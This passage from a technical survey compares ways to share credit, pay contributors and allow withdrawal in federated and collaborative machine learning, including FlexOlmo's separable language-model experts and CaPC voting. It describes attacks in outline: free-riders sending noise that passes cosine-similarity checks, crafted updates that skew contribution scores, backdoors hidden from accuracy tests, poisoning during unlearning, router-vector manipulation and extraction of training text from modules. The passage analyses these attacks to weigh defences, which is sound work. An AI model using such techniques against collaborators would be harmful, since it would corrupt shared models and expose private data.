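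In one test, a free-rider that uploaded random numbers was excluded early in training. However, the protection also lowered the honest parties' accuracy. With 12,000 handwritten digits split unequally among 20 parties, the best party's model reached 93.25%, compared with 90.64% when it trained alone and 96.26% under federated averaging. On census records with five parties, the best party gained 0.03 percentage points over training alone. Sim and colleagues' formula always gives the largest contributor the full joint model, whereas in the digit test the largest contributor would have done better with equal rewards.

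Xu and colleagues removed the need for a validation set. Their server scores each update by its cosine similarity to the combined update, so a party scores highly when it pushes the model in the direction the group is going. Low scorers count for less in the next round's average and receive fewer of the combined changes. In one test, five parties each had 600 digits, and three of them had wrong labels:

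| Wrong labels in the party's data | Average score | Share of each combined update withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.342 | 1.1% |
| None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |

The method also made the models more accurate. With 20 parties and unequal amounts of data, the parties' models averaged 96% accuracy on the digits, against 92% with federated averaging. Accuracy hardly changed when Xu and colleagues varied how much they withheld, so the gain probably came from giving good updates more weight. A consortium could weight updates this way and still give everyone the same model.

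However, cosine similarity to the group's update is an imperfect measure of contribution. An honest hospital with unusual patients may score poorly because its update points in a different direction from the others, which is also why Krum may discard it. C, which earned credit under the Shapley value for being different, may lose that credit under cosine similarity.

### The cost of scoring, and whose test it is

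Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model for every possible group of parties. Three hospitals can form seven groups, which is manageable. The five drug makers could form 31, and each company would belong to 16 of them. If each training run took as long as the original, each company's processors would be busy for well over a year instead of a month.

The usual shortcut is to train once, keep each party's updates, and test different combinations of them without retraining. Even that can be slow. When Xu and colleagues scored ten parties this way on the digits, the scoring took 141 times as long as the training, while their own method added 5% to the training time. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* also treats these approximations as incompatible with secure aggregation. Shortcuts make the scores less certain too. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*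 (2026) points out that randomness in both the training and the approximation affects the result. If C's score changes from run to run, C has good grounds to dispute its reward.

Most methods also need test data that all parties accept, and the choice of that data partly determines each party's reward. Sim and colleagues (2020) give the example of two hospitals that want to predict diabetes, one treating mainly women and the other mainly young patients. Each would want a test set that resembles its own patients. For the lung model, C's scans would look almost worthless if the test set came from A's patients, and essential if it came from C's.

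In *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*, each party publishes artificial records from a generator trained with differential privacy, asks the others to label them, and rates the others by comparing their labels with its own model's. This spreads the power to judge among the parties, but it also lets them give rivals unfairly low ratings.

Pejo and colleagues found that contribution scores changed substantially when they replaced simple averaging of the parties' updates with a method designed for varied or unreliable parties, such as Krum. They also designed updates that raised the sender's score or lowered a chosen competitor's while leaving the joint model largely intact. A consortium that monitors only the model's accuracy would probably miss such an attack. It should at least choose the method for combining updates before anyone sees a score.

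### Rewarding true data

When rewards depend on scores, parties may invent data to raise their scores. Copying records inflates a party's information gain as well as its record count, and a party that knows the test set can drop any records that don't resemble it.

The 2026 mechanism by Sim and colleagues, which tests data on hidden records, gives a group's data D the value

v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T)

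where p(T | D) is the probability that a model trained on D gives to the hidden records T, and p(T) is the probability before training. This score punishes overconfidence. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of patient are ill. A model that puts the risk at 70% earns an average log score of −0.61 per patient. If copied records push the model's estimate to 90%, the average falls to −0.76.

They then calculate Shapley values, or similar averages, from these scores. This is the first mechanism that provably combines collaborative fairness with an incentive to be truthful, if the parties agree on the Bayesian model and expect each other to be honest. In their main tests with three parties, the honest strategy beat five kinds of cheating, including copying, adding noise and inventing records. When they added a lot of noise to the hidden test answers, some kinds of cheating did better than honesty. Test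 accuracy would be a weaker basis for the score, because a party can plant a backdoor without changing the model's accuracy on ordinary records.

The guarantee doesn't hold for the 2020 reward rule, which divides each party's Shapley value by the largest one. A party's own data can change that largest value, so Sim and colleagues could not prove that honesty is optimal. The consortium would have to fix the divisor in advance, for instance from an earlier project. It would also have to cap the reward at the value of the joint model, which weakens the incentive to be honest. In one test with a cap, a party that submitted three copies of its data received the same maximum reward as an honest party.

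If the hospitals have no neutral source of hidden test data, the mechanism can set aside part of each party's data and score every party only on the parts that came from the others. In the tests, parties still did best by being honest. However, fairness is slightly weaker, since two parties that contribute equally may get different rewards. The proof also assumes that nobody poses as several parties, which hospitals can easily check when they sign a contract.

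*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward rule that needs no test data. The rule is strictly truthful when parties report categories and most of them are honest, which with three hospitals means that at most one cheats. Witt and colleagues tried it on language-model fine-tuning and circuit-board inspection.

### Scoring updates that nobody can see

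Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server can't test combinations of them. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues measure contributions using what remains visible. Every party sees the model before and after a round. Each party can also subtract its own update from the total to see how the model performs without that update, or add its update to the old model to see how the model performs with that update alone.

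Their Fair-Private score averages the two gains that A can measure, then scales the hospitals' averages so that they add up to the total. If the accuracy gains in the earlier example came from a single round, A's two gains would be 6 and 2, which average 4. B's average would also be 4, and C's would be 3. Scaling these averages to add up to 12 gives scores of 4.36, 4.36 and 3.27, which are very close to the Shapley values. But each hospital calculates its own score, and nobody can check it.

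The Everybody-Else score avoids self-assessment by calculating A's contribution from what B and C report about themselves. In the same example it gives 4.08, 4.08 and 3.84, so the differences shrink. It also rewards free-riders. Suppose A and B are each worth 6 alone and 12 together, and C adds nothing to anyone. The Shapley value would give C nothing, but Everybody-Else gives it 3 of the 12 points. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this in exchange for protection against self-promotion.

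The protection is also incomplete, because the scores are scaled to a fixed total and A can raise its own share by lowering the others' scores. If A reported that the model without its update was worth 5 instead of 10, its score would rise from 4.08 to 4.53. In tests on medical images and small photographs, both scores matched the Shapley ranking better than leave-one-out did, but the study assumes that the parties don't collude and that they train honestly.

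### Paying in tokens

Some designs pay contributors with tokens recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *FWeb3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) records contributions on the ledger, where a program makes the payments, and transfers the models separately. Over long-distance links, the overhead was 21.3% for transactions and 3.4% for data transfer. The system is meant for strangers who join and leave freely, and the paper contrasts it with wire transfers, which can take one to five business days. Three hospitals with a contract could pay each other once a year by bank transfer, so they have little need for tokens.

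Public ledgers create a conflict between secrecy and fair pay, because a published score reveals something about a party's data. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of paying 30 simulated clients who trained a digit-recognition network over 20 rounds. Five of the clients cheated. Two sent zeros, two sent random noise, and one resent old updates. In one version, the scores were public and clients earned tokens in proportion to them. In the other, each client used a zero-knowledge proof to show that its score was at least 50 out of 100 without revealing the score, and every client that passed earned the same amount.

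| | Public scores | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats' share of the tokens (they were 16.7% of clients) | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Average share per cheat | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Average share per honest client | 3.6% | 3.0% |

Part of the difference comes from paying every client that passes the same amount. If two honest hospitals score 75 and a free-rider scores 50, the free-rider gets a quarter of the tokens when they are split in proportion to the public scores, but a third when all three pass and split them equally. A client that sends noise also earns as much as an honest one if it passes.

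The larger problem was the score itself, which again was cosine similarity to the combined update. Each client's own update is part of that combination, so even random noise resembles it a little. The score of a noise update is roughly

‖δ_i‖ / (K · ‖δ̄‖)

where ‖δ_i‖ is the length of the noise update, K is the number of clients in the round, and ‖δ̄‖ is the length of the combined update. As the model improves, honest updates shrink and so does the combined one, but the noise stays the same size. With ten clients per round and noise of length 2.1, the noise passed once the combined update was shorter than 0.42. Honest clients' average score fell from 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five, while the noise senders' rose from 6 to 49. In one run, a noise sender took every token in the last four rounds.

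The effect would be stronger among three hospitals. If their updates have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions, as they may late in training, each scores 1/√3, or 0.58, so random noise would pass. Xu and colleagues' method also compares each update with a total that contains it. However, it scales the updates to the same length and gives low scorers less weight, which should limit the damage.

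Sendros and colleagues suggest comparing each update with the total of the others' updates, which removes the bias but makes the proofs more complex. They also suggest stopping training earlier or judging clients on their whole history. Their experiment gives strong reason to be wary of fixed pass marks, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy necessarily reduces fairness. It hid the scores only from the public, since a trusted coordinator saw every update. It also covered only one small network and three random runs, and the cheats' share under hidden scoring ranged from 15% to 32%.

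### When a party can get the better model elsewhere

Giving a party a weaker model works as an incentive only if it can't get a better one elsewhere. Hospital C might get the full model from A, which has a copy and loses little by sharing it if the two don't compete. Competing drug makers would guard their copies more carefully. Yan and colleagues list model theft and the reuse of other parties' updates among the ways contributors can collect unearned rewards.

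Parties with weakened models could also combine them. Among the three hospitals only C has one, but a larger group could have several. If the central party in Sim and colleagues' scheme drew separate noise for two of these models, their owners could average some of it away. The updates that Xu and colleagues' server sends are safer against this because every party gets the largest changes from the same list, so a party that gets fewer changes has none that are missing from a larger set.

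Public models also limit the scheme. If a free model performed as well as the one C receives as its reward, C would have no reason to contribute. The drug makers could be in this position if OpenBind publishes as many structures as it plans to.

The formulas do not account for the harm to patients when a hospital receives a less accurate model. At ρ = 1, C's model is 2.8 points less accurate than the one A and B use, although copying the better model would cost nothing. The hospitals could instead give everyone the full model and settle the difference in money. An equal split of the 12 points would be 4 each, so C, credited with 3.33, would pay A and B for a third of a point each. Sim and colleagues prefer to reward parties with models rather than money because some parties with valuable data have no funds, and because partners may disagree about the total. The hospitals would have to agree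 on what a point of accuracy is worth before training.

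## Designs that keep each owner's contribution removable

When a party leaves a consortium or is expelled, the joint model keeps what it learned from that party's data, spread across all its weights. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a single patient withdraws consent. The sure way to remove a contribution is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted records. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to act on a deletion request, with up to two more for complex cases, so a consortium that received requests regularly could be retraining all the time.

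### Removing a party's influence afterwards

Machine unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records, using less computation than retraining. A typical method trains the model to get those records wrong, then trains it on everyone else's data to restore the performance lost in the first step.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, tested six such methods. Ten parties with different mixes of data trained a network to sort photographs into 100 categories, and then one party left. The researchers ranked the departed party's photographs by how much the original model had memorised them. A photograph ranks high if models trained on it usually classify it correctly and models trained without it usually misclassify it.

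The methods seemed to remove the influence of the departed party's data as a whole, but not of the photographs that had been memorised most. The unlearned models got 57% to 64% of all the party's photographs right, compared with 61% for a model retrained without the party. They got 43% to 56% of the most memorised 5% right, compared with 22% for the retrained model. In a hospital, the most memorised scans would probably be those of unusual patients, who have the most to lose if their data are not fully removed.

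Wei and colleagues' own method resets the 40% of weights that the remaining parties' updates change least, then trains briefly on those parties' data. It came much closer, at 27%, and took about half as long as retraining. However, ranking the photographs requires models retrained without the departed party, so a consortium would have to do the retraining it hoped to avoid in order to run this check.

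Withdrawal also cannot remove what a model learns from the remaining parties' data. The retrained model had no access to the departed party's photographs during training, but it still got 61% of them right because other parties held similar ones. If hospital C leaves, the model will keep whatever it can also learn from A's and B's scans.

A departing party would have trouble checking that its contribution was removed. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira et al., 2025) compares the kinds of evidence a server could offer. A cryptographic proof can show that the server ran the agreed unlearning procedure, but not that the procedure removes all of the party's influence. An enclave's attestation shows that the right code started, but not that it ran to the end without interference. Tests on the finished model take little computation, but a dishonest server can invent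 the results.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) warns that the server could also adjust the model until it passes the deletion check. Some parties plant a harmless backdoor in their own data and check that it has gone. *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) points out that this confirms only the loss of the backdoor, and the model may keep everything else it learned from the same records. For language models, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods, and none met all four goals of forgetting the data, keeping the model useful, resisting membership inference and giving the user evidence of deletion.

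Malicious parties can also attack the unlearning process. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Liu and Ma, 2025) shows that those still taking part can send updates during unlearning that keep the model poisoned. If a consortium expels one of two colluding cheats, the other can therefore stop unlearning from repairing the model.

### How FlexOlmo keeps the owners apart

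Some designs never mix the owners' contributions. The best developed is FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025).

A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks in each block, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo gives each data owner an expert of its own:

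1. A developer trains an ordinary model on public data. This public model had 7 billion weights and trained for three days on 512 H100 processors.
2. Each owner downloads it and adds a second expert to every block, starting as a copy of the public one.
3. The owner trains only its new expert, on its own data and its own machines. The attention layers and the public expert stay fixed, so every owner's expert learns to work with the same partner.
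4. The owner also makes a routing vector, a list of numbers that describes its kind of text. It averages the vectors that a separate model assigns to a sample of its documents, then adjusts the result during training.
5. The owner sends in its expert and its routing vector, which together form its module. The developer puts the modules side by side and stacks the routing vectors to make the router.

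For a token with vector x, the router gives module i the score

s_i = r_i · x + b_i

where r_i is the routing vector and b_i is a small negative number for every module except the public one. The correction is there because each owner's module competed only against the public expert during training, and at use it competes against all the others too. The router picks the modules with the highest scores, and the block's output is the average of their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores.

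Suppose x = (1, 2) and the routing vectors are (0.5, 0.5) for the public module, (0.2, 1.0) for hospital A and (1.0, 0.1) for hospital C. A correction of −0.3 applies to each hospital's score. The scores are 1.5 for the public module, 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9 for A and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 for C. If all three are active, the softmax gives weights of 0.49 to A, 0.33 to the public module and 0.18 to C. If A withdraws, the developer deletes A's module and its row in the router. The other scores stay the same, and the weights become 0.65 for the public module and 0.35 for C.

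This removal is complete because A's data never changed any weight outside A's module. The guarantee weakens slightly if the developer, after merging, tunes all the routing vectors together on public documents that resemble the owners' data. C's vector then adapts to the presence of A's module, so to remove A completely the developer would have to go back to the original vectors and repeat the tuning without A.

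### What separate training costs in quality

Shi and colleagues used seven datasets to stand in for restricted data, covering news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The full model has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for each token because the router picks four of the eight modules.

They report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks. The average score in their main results rises from 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24%, so the 41% must come from a different way of averaging. Most of the gain is in areas that the public data hardly covered. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2, but the general multiple-choice score rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

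The comparison with joint training comes from a smaller version, with the public data and three of the seven datasets:

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without the fixed public partner in training | 38.8 |
| Best earlier way of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| Joint training on half the data, same computing as FlexOlmo | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
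| Joint training on all the data, twice the computing | 51.5 |

Owners who could pool everything and pay for twice the computing would therefore do 3.7 points better. That is a modest loss in exchange for being able to withdraw. The test was favourable, though, because one team trained all the modules on data it had cleaned itself.

### Switching a module off

When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. The loss could only be small, because the public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing and the full model 80.7. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, told readers of the institute's newsletter that an owner could opt out "without any major damage" (Ai2, 2025). The damage would be greater if a consortium lost its only mathematics module.

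The consortium can also trace a suspicious answer by switching off one module at a time and seeing when the error disappears. This tests the cause directly, without the retraining that CalTrain's search would need. It identifies the owner but not the record, and it could miss an error that two modules produce together.

Honest owners can expel a cheat the same way. A cheat can still manipulate the router, because each owner supplies its own routing vector. If hospital C made its vector ten times longer, the router would send its module far more tokens than it should, so the other owners should check the vectors' lengths before merging.

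Only whoever controls the copy in use can switch off a module in it. If each hospital holds all the modules, hospital A's withdrawal depends on B and C deleting A's module, and A can't check that they have. The contract has to cover this, as it does for an ordinary joint model, but with separate modules B and C can comply in an afternoon. If a single patient withdraws consent, A retrains its own module without that patient's records and sends out a replacement, and the others don't have to retrain anything.

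### What a published module gives away

Keeping contributions separate also exposes each owner more. In federated averaging with masks, hospital A sees only the sum of everyone's changes. In FlexOlmo, A receives C's module as a file and can subtract the public expert that C started from, which leaves the effect of C's data alone. Masks can't prevent this, because hiding the separate modules would make them impossible to remove separately.

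Shi and colleagues tried to extract training text from the mathematics data, the smallest of their datasets and the one they trained on most often. For each of 10,000 documents, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and had it generate ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
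| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

The full model leaks less than the ordinary one, probably because other modules also contribute to its output. But a partner who holds the files can switch the other modules off, so 1.6% is the more relevant figure for a consortium. However, partners see the module only once, when it is finished, and a single snapshot reveals much less than a party's updates from every round.

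Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy. Each owner can decide this alone, but it also has to add all the noise itself, which could remove most of the module's value if the dataset is small.

The routing vector also leaks information. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) points out that it reveals the average of an owner's private documents. The later adjustment blurs this average but probably doesn't hide it. A drug maker's average could show which disease it is working on, though it doesn't expose any one patient. *MetaMoE* mixes public documents into the average and proves that nobody can recover the private part without knowing how many private records there are. Partners in a consortium usually know this number. If C has 2,000 records and adds 500 public ones, its vector is 80% private average and 20% public average, and A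 can compute the public part and subtract it.

### Follow-up designs in 2026

Jiang and colleagues also found that FlexOlmo's advantage depends on the data. On three sets of common-sense questions, a merged model of 8 billion weights scored 77.5% with FlexOlmo's method and 80.5% when they simply averaged the owners' weights. On three very different kinds of photograph, FlexOlmo scored 92.9% and averaging 74.2%. Their own method scored 81.6% on the questions, about the same as joint training, and 94.5% on the photographs, a point below joint training. It achieves these scores partly by tuning all the expert modules together at the end, on public data. The modules therefore adapt to one another, and removing one no longer leaves the rest unaffected.

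Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found a similar conflict when they taught modules new behaviour instead of new knowledge. With the shared layers fixed, a module for using software tools scored 20.3, hardly better than no training. It scored 46.4 when they let it change the layers that read and write tokens. Modules trained with reinforcement learning changed all the shared layers, and the researchers averaged the different versions of those layers when merging.

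The merged model scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for full retraining. Replacing only the code module raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other score by more than two points. Such a design allows updates with little compute, but deleting an owner's module would not fully remove that owner's influence, because some of it is in the shared layers.

Every FlexOlmo module adds more than four billion weights, which is a burden for a hospital with modest computers. According to Ai2 (2026), a Danish national project has reduced most of the modules to small added matrices, as in LoRA, so the model can run on consumer hardware.

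### CaPC: asking the others to vote

An earlier design avoids sharing models at all. In CaPC, which Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, present, each hospital trains its own model, of any design, and asks the others for help with scans it finds hard. If hospital C has such a scan, the protocol goes like this:

1. C encrypts the scan with homomorphic encryption and sends it to the other hospitals.
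2. Each of them runs its own model on the encrypted scan. The result is a vote for one diagnosis, which a two-party computation splits into two random-looking shares, one for C and one for the answering hospital.
3. The answering hospitals send their shares to a neutral helper, the privacy guardian, which adds them up and adds random noise. C adds up its own shares.
4. C and the guardian jointly compute which diagnosis has the most votes after the noise. Only C learns the answer.
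5. C adds the scan and its new label to its training data and retrains its own model.

Suppose 30 hospitals vote "ill" and 15 vote "healthy", and the noise added to these counts is −4 and +3. The totals become 26 and 18, and C learns only "ill". One patient's record can influence only one hospital's model, and therefore one vote, so the noise has to hide a single vote rather than a whole gradient.

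In a test with 50 parties and small colour photographs, the parties that asked questions gained 4.09 percentage points of accuracy. In a test with 250 parties and images of house numbers, they gained 1.92 points when all the models had the same design and 2.64 when the designs differed. Gains were larger where a party had few examples of some categories, up to 9.94 points on a measure that counts every category equally. Each party could ask about 550 questions before using up its privacy budget, which was ε = 2 for the house numbers, a meaningful limit, and ε = 20 for the photographs, which guarantees very little.

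The method works poorly for a group of three because C would get only two votes, and noise as large as that used with 50 parties would determine the answer. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that each party split its data and train many small models. Hospitals A and B could together train 40 models, each on 200 scans, and give C 40 votes, though each vote would come from a weaker model.

The guardian must follow the protocol and must not collude with anyone. Running a model on encrypted input took 100 to 1,000 times as long as running it on unencrypted input. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, related design that splits each owner's model into secret shares and has all the owners compute a joint answer by MPC. Processing one photograph with a small network took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five, compared with half a millisecond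 without protection. These tests ran on a single laptop with no network delays. Computation times like these are tolerable for a difficult diagnosis but not for routine screening.

Seo and colleagues' system lets an owner enforce its withdrawal. Every owner holds one share of every model, and no model runs without all its shares. If an owner deletes its share of its own model, that model can never run again, whatever the others do. The remaining owners would then have to split their models into new shares among themselves.

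### The three arrangements compared

| | One fused model | FlexOlmo | CaPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Masks, MPC or an enclave can hide each contribution | Records stay at home, but partners receive a module made from one owner's data | Records and models stay at home; partners see only noisy winning labels |
| Tracing a fault | Needs stored fingerprints, gradients or updates | Switch modules off in turn | Nobody can see who voted for what |
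| Withdrawal | Retrain, or unlearn without a reliable check | Delete the module from every copy | Stop answering; labels already given remain |
| Reward | The joint model, or a deliberately weaker one | The public model with all or some of the modules | A better version of the party's own model |

CaPC is weakest at tracing errors to their source. An answering hospital never sees the scan, or even its own vote, so if C later finds that a label was wrong, neither C nor the voters can tell whose model caused the error. One bad party does little damage in a large group, where it has one vote in 50. After it leaves, the labels it influenced still affect the other parties' models, and the noise limits only what those labels reveal about its records.

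Calculating rewards with the Shapley value takes much less computation with FlexOlmo's modules, because the consortium can test combinations of the same files instead of training a model for each group. The consortium could also give a small contributor a model with some modules left out. In CaPC, a party that answers with random votes can ask as many questions as anyone else, and the secrecy of the votes hides its free-riding. Seo and colleagues faced the same problem and paid every party an equal share, because without known correct answers they had no objective way to measure each party's contribution.
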